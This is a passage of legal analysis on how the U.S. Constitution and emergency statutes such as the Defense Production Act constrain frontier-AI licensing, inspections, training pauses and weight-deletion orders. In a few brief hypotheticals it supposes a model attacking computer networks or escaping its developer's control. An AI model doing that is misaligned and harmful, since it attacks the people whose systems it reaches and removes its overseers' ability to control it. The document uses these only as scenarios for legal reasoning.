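The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors could not enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical company without a warrant if the owner objected. But inspectors did not need evidence of a violation to get a warrant. They only had to show that they had picked the company under a neutral plan.

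Businesses in "closely regulated" industries get less Fourth Amendment protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers without a warrant searched a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search, 6–3, and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve it. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice of what inspectors may examine and limiting the inspectors' discretion. New York's law met the last condition because it confined inspections to business hours and to the yard's records, vehicles and parts.

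In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. It struck down, 5–4, a Los Angeles rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It said that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare." A business outside the exception must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing.

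Frontier AI fits the exception for closely regulated industries better than hotels do, because the case for regulating it rests on danger. Its newness does not rule it out. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which allowed warrantless mine inspections, the Supreme Court reasoned that if only a long history of regulation counted, a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. A developer would reply that explosions had killed miners for generations, while the worst harms from AI are still forecasts, and that no federal licensing system for AI exists. Congress could weaken the second objection by enacting detailed security standards and audits. Simply declaring the industry closely regulated would not be enough, since Los Angeles could then have done the same with hotels. A court could reasonably go either way, so a careful drafter would not depend on the exception.

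The SAFE AI Act draft would station government evaluators inside AI companies, much as federal inspectors already work full time in slaughterhouses and nuclear plants. The scope of the evaluators' access is a further problem, because someone with an employee's login could see much more than a meat inspector does, including source code, staff messages, customers' conversations and the company's plans to lobby against its regulator. To satisfy *Burger*, the statute should list what evaluators may examine, such as models awaiting approval, security logs and test records. Customers' conversations need separate protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, and a chat log can reveal at least as much.

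These rules would still apply if the testers were private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads ran under federal regulations, although it upheld the tests. The Amendment would probably also apply to inspections by a verifier that a developer had to hire and admit under the FRONTIER Act.

Congress could make an inspection program fairly safe from Fourth Amendment challenge even if courts do not treat AI as a closely regulated industry. Evaluators could routinely run scheduled tests. If a developer objected to a demand, it would have to preserve the files while a judge or an independent hearing officer decided the objection within days. For a surprise search, the agency could get a warrant without telling the developer. The developer might still argue that a permanent right of entry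 is a taking under *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (Supreme Court, 2021), but that is a claim for compensation, and the decision left room for ordinary safety inspections.

### What the government can ask in exchange for a license

The unconstitutional conditions doctrine restricts the government's ability to avoid these constitutional limits by arguing that a developer agrees to a license's terms when it applies. Under *Perry v. Sindermann* (Supreme Court, 1972), a public college could refuse to renew a teacher's contract for almost any reason, but not because he had criticized its governing board. The rule also applies to licenses. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court objected that states could otherwise reduce a group's First Amendment rights just by requiring it to have a license.

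Even if Congress may ban training above 10²⁶ operations, it may not license the training on condition that the developer stop criticizing AI policy. Officials have long argued that the power to ban something includes the lesser power to allow it on conditions. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Posadas de Puerto Rico Associates v. Tourism Company* (1986), reasoning that a government that could ban casino gambling could also ban advertisements for it. It has since abandoned that view. In *Greater New Orleans Broadcasting Association v. United States* (1999), it said that power over an activity does not necessarily include power over speech about the activity.

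Other conditions are harder to judge, and the closest guidance comes from cases on land permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The state said the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and agreed only on the condition that the couple let the public walk across their beachfront. The Supreme Court rejected the condition because it did nothing about the blocked view. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that a demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects.

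The Court has not extended these two tests to business licenses generally, and a government lawyer would argue that a license is a privilege the developer can decline. But the Court said in *Nollan* that building on one's own land is not a "governmental benefit" merely because it requires a permit. A company that trains a model on its own chips with its own money is in much the same position, and if its data centers are in Texas, it cannot avoid a national license by choosing another country's law. A court that followed *Nollan* would readily accept inspections of the cluster where a licensed run takes place, because the license is partly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. It would be more skeptical of a condition that allowed inspection of every computer in the company, including those used for small models that need no license.

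A developer would not have to accept a license condition before challenging it in court. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner refused a water agency's terms, and the agency denied him a permit. The Supreme Court held that he could still challenge the demand, because an agency could otherwise avoid review by phrasing each condition as a reason for denial.

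## Property claims: takings and due process

A developer that cannot overturn a pause or win a license may still ask the government to pay for its losses. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation," so the clause constrains AI policy mainly through the money the government might owe. The amendment's due process guarantee mostly concerns how officials reach a decision.

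Courts nearly always require the government to pay when it seizes or occupies property. If a law only limits how owners use their property, courts usually weigh several factors, and owners usually lose. A pause limits use, so most developers would start with the weaker type of claim.

### Seizing property and entering it

Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the government take half the stock of the major AI companies, arguing that they built their models from humanity's books, art and research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) calls this a plain taking. It cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept cable equipment on a small part of her roof. Sanders calls his plan a one-time tax, and taxes are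 not takings. But one of his stated aims is to give the government control of the companies, which a tax does not normally do.

The government must pay for goods it takes, just as it must pay for land. The Supreme Court held this in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a federal program that required raisin growers to give up part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, to keep prices from falling. The government would likewise have to pay if it took a developer's chips for its own projects. An order to hand over a copy of the model weights is less familiar, because the developer would keep the original. But much of the weights' value comes from competitors not having them, so a developer would have a strong claim to payment.

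Requiring owners to let people onto their property can also be a taking, even if the government seizes nothing. A California rule let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year (NAHB, *U.S. Supreme Court Embraces Property Owner's Right to Exclude*, 2021). In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the rule took the farmers' right to keep people out. Evaluators stationed inside an AI company would be there far longer, but the decision's exception for inspections tied to a license might cover them. Even if a developer won, it might collect little, because compensation depends on the owner's loss and the evaluators would use only a few desks.

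### Limits on use

A developer challenging a pause would prefer the rule from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state barred him from building homes on them. The trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

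This rule rarely applies. A 95 percent loss in value is not enough, and a data center that can still serve existing models keeps much of its value. The Court also limited the rule to land, saying that owners of other property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if it is useful only for sale.

Courts judge most other restrictions under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (Supreme Court, 1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Court found no taking, because the owner could still run the station profitably and could transfer some of its building rights to nearby lots. Courts applying the test consider how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. They compare the loss with the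 value of the whole property, not just the part the rule affects.

Two older Supreme Court decisions favor the government. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), Peter Mugler had built a brewery before the state banned alcohol, and the ban cut its value from about $10,000 to $2,500. The Court held that Kansas did not have to pay him for banning a use that it considered harmful to the public. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, including feathers that traders had acquired legally. The traders could still keep the feathers, give them away or charge people to see them. A release licensing requirement that stopped a developer from selling a model but let its staff use it would leave the developer with more than the traders kept.

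### The wartime closure of the gold mines

The closest precedent for an AI pause is an order from the Second World War. In 1941 the United States was running short of copper, other industrial metals and the machinery to mine them. Officials gave gold mines the lowest priority for equipment, and by March 1942 the mines that later sued had only the supplies they already held. Copper mines then ran short of skilled workers.

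On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board issued Order L-208, which applied only to gold mining. Operators had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except basic maintenance. The order exempted mines whose 1941 output was small and let owners appeal on grounds of hardship. It remained in force for almost 33 months, until June 30, 1945.

Six mining companies sued the federal government for compensation over a wartime order that shut their gold mines, and they won in the Court of Claims. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton wrote that the government had not occupied the mines, used their equipment, or needed the gold. It had only wanted to stop the mines from using scarce machinery and labor. The companies called the order arbitrary because they already could not buy equipment and few of their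 workers moved to copper mines. Burton replied that officials had made a reasoned decision based on what they expected, and that temporary economic limits were insignificant compared with the lives and freedom that people lose in war without payment.

The Court had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), after the government seized and ran a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in *Central Eureka*, thought the government's actions in the two cases had the same practical effect. He wrote that no other wartime order had by its terms shut down a lawful, productive industry at such cost. The mines had no other profitable use, and the government got everything it wanted from them, which was for their workers to leave. He argued that payment should not depend on whether officials took "the ceremonial step of planting the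 American flag on the mining premises."

A pause on AI training would look much like L-208. A compute threshold would spare small projects, as L-208's tonnage limit did. Developers could keep serving existing models, whereas the gold mines could do little but maintenance. Because the government would not run the data centers or use the chips, Burton's point about possession would apply even in peacetime, though his point about wartime sacrifice would not.

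A pause meant to prevent accidents would be easier to defend against a takings claim than L-208, because it would stop a dangerous activity, as the Kansas alcohol ban did. Harlan's dissent would be more persuasive if Congress stopped private training to move chips and engineers into a government AI project. The government would then gain resources from the shutdown, even if it never entered a data center.

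### Peacetime moratoriums

The Supreme Court considered a peacetime moratorium in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Construction around Lake Tahoe was washing nutrients into the water and feeding algae, so a regional agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land for 32 months while it prepared a plan. Landowners argued that *Lucas* applied because they had lost every economic use of their lots during that time.

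The Court ruled against the owners, 6–3. It reasoned that if owners could treat each period of time as separate property, even an ordinary wait for a building permit would count as a total loss. The lots would regain their value once the moratorium ended. The Court also worried that officials who had to pay for every delay would rush their work. Congress could make the same argument for a pause while an agency developed safety tests. But the owners had not pursued a *Penn Central* claim, so the Court left open the possibility that some moratoriums would require payment, and it said that one lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

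Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that a temporary ban on all use is no different from a lease the government forces on the owner. The government had paid for such leases during the Second World War. He also counted a later court injunction against building, which brought the ban's total length to nearly six years.

*State ex rel. AWMS Water Solutions v. Mertz* (2026) concerned a much longer closure on safety grounds. AWMS, which disposed of wastewater from oil and gas drilling, spent about $5.6 million on two injection wells in Ohio. In 2014, months after the wells opened, the state traced two small earthquakes to the site and suspended both. One reopened within weeks, but the busier one stayed closed until May 2021. A lower court found a partial taking, partly because regulators had "dragged [their] heels" over the company's plans to restart. The Supreme Court of Ohio unanimously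 reversed, applying the federal Takings Clause.

AWMS hurt its claim by warning investors that earthquakes might lead the state to shut its wells. According to Inverse Condemnation's *Ohio Temporarily Shutting Down Injection Wells After Earthquakes* (2026), the court concluded that a company in such a heavily regulated business could not reasonably expect to keep operating. The government would cite AI executives' public warnings in the same way. A developer could answer that AWMS needed a state permit from the start, while no federal law required a license to train AI models when the developer built its data centers. That answer would be weaker for a data center built after Congress began seriously considering such a law.

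A pending lawsuit may show whether a government that bans an entire technology must compensate property owners. Inverse Condemnation (2026), a blog whose writers' law firm represents the plaintiffs, reports a challenge to New York's ban on fracking, which extracts gas by breaking underground rock. The plaintiffs compare the ban to the one in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), where the Supreme Court held that a Pennsylvania law against mining coal beneath homes went "too far" because it destroyed mining rights the company had kept when it sold the surface.

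The Supreme Court may also become more sympathetic to owners. Wolf (2026) argues in *Cornerstones and Keystones* that the Roberts Court has quietly overruled several takings precedents by ignoring or weakening important language in them. Critics want the Court to go further. A critique of *Penn Central* published by the Civitas Institute argues that the line between regulatory and physical takings has "no constitutional or logical pedigree." But in March 2026 the Court passed up a chance to revise the law by declining a water-rights case, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026), and *Penn Central* and *Tahoe-Sierra* still control.

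### Six idle months, or deleted weights

An example with invented numbers shows how the *Penn Central* test might work. Suppose a data center would earn $100 million a month after operating costs, or $6 billion over five years. Each month, $60 million comes from training and $40 million from serving existing models. Congress then bans large training runs for six months. The developer moves some idle chips to serving customers and earns an extra $20 million a month, which reduces its monthly loss from $60 million to $40 million.

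| Invented scenario | Loss | Share of the center's $6 billion value |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, steady earnings | $240 million | 4 percent |
| Six-month pause early on, when monthly earnings are twice the average | $480 million | 8 percent |
| Three-year pause, steady earnings | $1.44 billion | 24 percent |

The second row assumes the developer loses the same 40 percent of earnings during the pause. It reflects an argument the Tahoe landowners did not have, because an empty lot can regain its value after a moratorium, while a chip may be nearly obsolete by then. Even so, the Supreme Court has accepted much larger losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), it let Los Angeles close a brickyard whose owner said his land would fall in value from $800,000 to $60,000.

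The other two factors would probably favor the government as well. The developer's expectations would depend on when it built the center and what it knew about possible regulation. A safety rule that covers every developer looks less like a seizure than does an order that benefits the government or a competitor. A six-month pause would therefore probably not be a taking, but a three-year pause would be harder to defend, especially if the agency had stopped working on the tests that justified it.

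An order to delete trained weights would be more serious. Suppose a developer expects $3 billion from a finished model, and an agency orders it to erase every copy. A court that treats the weights as separate property would find a total and permanent loss, while a court that compares the loss with the developer's overall value of $100 billion would find a loss of 3 percent. The developer would have the better argument for treating the weights separately, because it could license or sell them on their own. Even then, *Lucas* might not apply, because weights are not land.

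The government could rely on *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) to argue that it owes developers no compensation. Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to apple orchards, and the Supreme Court did not require the state to pay for the trees. This precedent would help most if a model had already attacked computer networks or tried to escape its developer's control, and less if the developer had trained the model legally before Congress lowered the compute threshold.

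A more recent comparison is the Justice Department's 2018 order that people destroy or surrender bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected the owners' takings claim because existing law banned machine guns and let the agency interpret the ban. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's interpretation in 2024. No comparable federal ban covers frontier model weights, so *McCutchen* offers little support for deleting them without payment. Congress could reduce the compensation it might owe by ordering developers to store weights offline rather than delete them, which would let developers regain some of the value later.

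### Trade secrets in an agency's files

A licensing agency would also hold information that developers want to keep secret. Monsanto, a chemical company, gave the EPA health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. The EPA could use that data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such use or disclosure could be a taking, but only for data the company submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Later submissions did not qualify because the company knew the terms when it applied.

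In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) expects more claims like Monsanto's because AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets. He argues that weights cannot be copyrighted, since a mathematical process produces them, and that patents cover few of the improvements behind a new model. Publishing a trade secret permanently ends its legal protection. But a company has to identify an actual secret, and xAI's challenge to California's training-data law first failed because the company had not done so.

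Musser suggests that an agency could reduce its risk by not promising secrecy. Some scholars reply that forcing a company to give up trade secrets to get a license is an unconstitutional condition. The government's answer would depend on whether courts view the license as a valuable government benefit. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court treated permission to sell a hazardous pesticide as such a benefit, but not the ability to sell raisins. An agency would compare a frontier model to the pesticide.

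However, a reporting requirement is easier to defend against a First Amendment claim if the reports are confidential. It would be better to promise confidentiality with narrow exceptions, such as warning the public about an immediate danger, than to refuse to promise it at all. Listing the exceptions in advance would let developers know the terms before they applied.

### Where developers sue and when the government pays

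A developer seeking compensation for a federal taking would normally sue under the Tucker Act of 1887, which lets the Court of Federal Claims hear constitutional claims for money against the United States. That court handles claims above $10,000, without a jury, and the developer has six years to file. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit.

The government does not have to pay owners before taking their property. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that the right to compensation arises when the taking occurs, but that courts generally should not block a taking if the owner can sue for payment afterward. A developer could therefore win compensation years later and still have no right to train during the pause. The government can end the restriction at any time, but under *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (Supreme Court, 1987), it must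 still pay for the period when the restriction was a taking.

State laws can be easier to block than federal ones. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have led to publication of cigarette ingredients. Musser attributes the ruling to the law's lack of any way to compensate the companies. For federal laws, the Tucker Act normally provides a way to seek compensation. Musser also recommends arbitration, which Congress provided in the pesticide law, to settle payment without a full lawsuit.

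Compensation for a taking would be hard to calculate. Courts usually award market value, or rental value for a temporary taking. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that a fair public auction sets the compensation when the government sells property for unpaid taxes, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Nobody regularly auctions frontier model weights, so a judge would have to choose between experts' estimates of future revenue.

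A developer can also lose its claim by suing at the wrong time. Federal law generally prevents the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case if the plaintiff already has another case pending against the government based on the same facts. A developer that first sued in district court to block a pause might have to finish that case before seeking money, and could miss the six-year filing deadline as a result.

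A takings claim is harder to resolve if a court decides that officials had no legal power to issue the order. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords from evicting many tenants who had not paid rent. The Supreme Court concluded in 2021 that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its authority, and landlords sued for compensation. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit voted 2–1 to let the claim proceed because officials had acted in good faith and within their normal duties.

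The full court declined to rehear the case in June 2025. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that a century of Supreme Court cases prevents officials from committing public money through acts that Congress never authorized. He said the landlords' remedy was an order stopping the ban, and warned that the government might owe more than $50 billion. Judge Raymond Chen defended the result but asked the Supreme Court to settle the question. Poist (2025), writing for a landlords' association in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, reports that the government let its deadline to appeal pass that November.

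Under *Darby*, if an administration based an AI order on a strained reading of an old statute, a developer could get the order set aside and then sue for its losses while it was in force. The developer would still have to prove a taking. That would be harder for it than for the landlords in *Darby*, because they had lost control over who occupied their buildings, while a pause would leave developers in possession of their data centers.

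### When officials must give notice and a hearing

A developer that wants to keep working can use a due process claim to ask a court to set aside an order that officials issued unfairly. The developer must first show that it has a property or liberty interest at stake. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a public university let a professor's one-year contract expire. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because nothing entitled him to renewal, even though he had hoped for it.

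A developer's claim to a first training license may depend on how much discretion the statute gives officials. If they can refuse for almost any reason, the developer can only hope for approval. If they must grant the license whenever the plans meet published standards, the developer has a stronger claim to an entitlement, though the Supreme Court has not settled whether applicants have such a right. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model before it exists, but warn that heavy spending on preparation could support one. They recommend that the law specify when an entitlement begins and that licenses expire unless the developer renews them.

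Those recommendations would settle the status of the license, but not of the developer's other property. The developer owns its chips with or without a license, and it has an interest in finished weights as soon as it makes them. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. The government argued that the company had known about the risk when it bought the projects, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company's property rights had already vested and that it was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before losing them.

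Once a protected interest exists, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Supreme Court, 1976) to decide what procedures due process requires. They weigh the private interest, the risk of error under the existing procedures, the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Court upheld the procedure because the decision to end benefits depended largely on written medical reports, he could respond in writing, and he could get a full hearing later.

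Decisions about AI licenses would often depend on written evidence too, such as test results and security plans. Before revoking a license, an agency should normally explain its reasons, share the evidence it can safely disclose and let the developer respond. It might not need to hold a trial first, but it could not refuse to consider the central issue. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a child had ridden her bicycle into an uninsured clergyman's car, and Georgia suspended his driver's license because he had not posted security for the damages claimed. The Supreme Court objected that the state had suspended the license over his possible liability but would not consider whether he was at fault. Likewise, an agency that revoked a license because of a cyberattack would have to let the developer argue that its model had not caused the attack.

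In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterward. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let officials seize poultry without a prior hearing because they believed it was rotten. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), it upheld immediate orders to stop dangerous mining, partly because companies could quickly seek relief. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would probably meet this standard, since a developer could demand an expedited hearing. An agency without a real emergency would have more trouble defending a deadline like the 90-minute one Anthropic faced in June 2026.

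A general pause would not require individual hearings. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent. The Supreme Court held that when a rule affects so many people, they are not each entitled to be heard. A pause would affect far fewer parties, but if Congress enacted it as a general rule, developers would have to make their case through the legislative process.

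### Vague terms

Due process also requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids and to set standards for the officials who enforce it. Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can consult lawyers or ask the agency for guidance. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a license requirement for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, but said courts should be stricter about vagueness when a law carries criminal penalties or threatens constitutional rights such as free speech.

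A licensing requirement for "frontier models" could be too vague to satisfy due process if Congress defined them only as the most capable general-purpose models. A developer cannot know before training a model how it will rank, and competitors may have better, unannounced models. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is much clearer, although an agency would still have to explain which computations count. For example, a developer might use one model to write training data for another, or abandon a run and reuse part of the result.

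A licensing law's definition of danger may be more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than its compute threshold. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court did not question laws that apply a similar standard to what someone actually did.

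An agency could therefore judge the risk of a particular model from its tests and security plans. A criminal ban on any training run that "might lead to superintelligence" would be much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because developers would have to guess about a system nobody has built. Congress could reduce this risk by punishing only knowing violations and requiring the agency to answer developers' questions before a run begins. The agency could also clarify terms by regulation, as long as it did so before penalizing anyone.

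### Why the broader claims add little

Some developers might argue that a pause violates due process however fair its procedures are. This theory is called substantive due process, and it protects certain fundamental rights that the Constitution does not list, such as the right to marry. In the early 20th century the Supreme Court also used it to strike down business regulations, but it abandoned that approach in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), which upheld a minimum wage for women. Under *Washington v. Glucksberg* (Supreme Court, 1997), courts look for rights deeply rooted in the nation's history. Mark and Scher find no such right to technological innovation. Without a speech claim, courts would therefore apply only rational basis review to a pause.

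Equal protection claims would usually face the same lenient test. Congress could treat large developers differently because they run the largest training projects, even if some smaller companies were equally dangerous. A developer could argue that officials had singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of land to connect her to the water supply when it asked her neighbors for only 15 feet, but she had to show that the village had no rational reason for the difference. Mark and Scher advise regulators to document each developer's failures so they can explain why one company lost its license and another did not.

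## Emergency powers: the Defense Production Act and IEEPA

Two existing statutes are usually suggested as ways for a president to act against a model considered dangerous without waiting for Congress to pass a licensing law. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry toward national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president, during a declared emergency, restrict dealings that involve foreign countries or their citizens. The DPA could be used to delay a training run and provides a fairly good basis for requiring reports, but neither statute clearly allows a pause.

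### The steel seizure

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the nation's steel mills to keep the military supplied. Truman cited no particular statute and relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that such an order needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, arguing that soldiers needed the steel and that Truman had reported to Congress at once and offered to follow its decision.

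Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized him to act, because he adds Congress's powers to his own. If Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend on events. If he acts against Congress's wishes, he can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had set up other procedures for strikes and had declined in 1947 to let presidents seize plants to end them.

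A president who, without citing a statute, ordered a developer to stop training would be in the zone of twilight at best. Congress has not voted down such a power for AI, and pending bills are weak evidence of what it wants. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, however, a president who bypassed the Act's exclusive procedure for emergency orders would be defying Congress.

The original DPA had a title that let the government requisition property, though Truman did not follow its procedures when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with others on wages, prices and labor disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president therefore cannot use today's DPA to take over a data center.

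### Priority orders

Title I of the DPA lets the president require a company to accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of its other work. A company that willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers could face up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Priority orders could delay a training run without forbidding it. Suppose a cluster could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in 29 days, but the military orders 60 percent of its capacity to search military software for security flaws. The run would take about 73 days on the remaining chips. The government would have to pay for the capacity and have a real defense use for it. The developer could rent chips elsewhere unless similar orders had taken those too.

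The developer would probably have no claim against a cloud company that broke its contract to make room for the military. The DPA shields companies from liability for complying with government orders, and the protection can extend to informal requests. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Fifth Circuit threw out a judgment of more than $24 million against an aircraft maker that had delivered Eastern's jets late. During the Vietnam War, officials had asked the maker to put military work first, often without issuing formal orders.

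The first prominent threat to use Title I against an AI developer was meant to widen access to a model rather than restrict it. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not give way (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic still refused, and instead of forcing it to supply its products, the administration told federal agencies to stop using them.

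The legal basis for the threat was uncertain. Commerce Department regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without those two limits. The Pentagon could have answered that the model was the same and only the contract differed, and that the regulations let the Commerce Department override a refusal. Another exception covers items that a company makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years, which could protect an internal model. A priority order requires a company to do work, so the government could not use one to stop training.

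### Whether "allocate" can mean "stop"

Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defense. This is the closest the DPA comes to a power to forbid training. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop or reduce production, or bar it from using particular materials or facilities. It can also cap how much of a material goes to a specific use, for example by limiting the share of advanced chips that developers can devote to training.

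Presidents and agencies have used this kind of power to prohibit activities. The Second World War order that closed the gold mines rested on an earlier statute with nearly the same allocation language. In *L.P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld an order under that statute barring a Washington, D.C., fuel dealer from receiving oil for resale for about a year. The dealer had ignored the rationing rules. The Court reasoned that officials could keep a scarce product from someone who would misuse it, but could not use the power simply to punish. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the DPA's allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval.

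Each of those orders saved a scarce resource for people who needed it more, but a safety pause would stop developers from training without allocating their idle chips to anyone else. Commerce's regulations permit allocation orders only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would severely disrupt normal supplies for a long time. A president could change the regulations, but courts would still ask whether the statute's word "allocate" covers an order meant to leave machines unused.

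The government's best reply rests on the DPA's definition of national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids. If a new model were likely to be used to attack those systems, withholding the chips it needed would promote national defense in an ordinary sense. That argument fits the definition well but stretches the meaning of "allocate." It would also turn a supply law into a licensing power over a whole industry, so a challenger could invoke the major questions doctrine. Rinehart found no clear provision in the DPA for stopping domestic AI development.

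The president also cannot use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the market enough to cause appreciable hardship. A rule that kept advanced chips from every company training a frontier model would probably need both findings. But the restriction mentions only materials, so the government could argue that it does not apply to an order about data centers, which are facilities.

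A June 2026 amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit such controls to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential. The amendment is not law, but it shows that some legislators see prolonged control of a civilian market as an abuse of the Act.

Whether a court would uphold an order suspending frontier training might depend on whether the order meets a defense need for computing power. Suppose hackers are using AI to attack hospitals, and the military lacks the computing power to find the flaws they exploit. The president orders the owners of the largest clusters to suspend frontier training for 60 days and run the military's software instead. If officials could document the shortage, a court would probably uphold the order, even though it stopped training as a side effect. Now suppose the president orders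 the same owners to suspend training because the next model might escape control, but lets them use the chips for anything else. A court would probably set that order aside because it meets no defense demand for computing power, even though its immediate effect on training is the same.

### Money and information

Title III lets the president support domestic production with grants, loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The government could similarly pay for secure data centers and attach conditions to the money, but Title III does not restrict anyone who declines it.

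Title VII is more useful for overseeing AI. It lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the DPA, including to study whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department has long used this power to send companies mandatory surveys.

President Joe Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in an executive order of October 30, 2023. Companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests for dangerous behavior. These requirements covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second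 also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At full speed, a cluster of that size could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in under 12 days.

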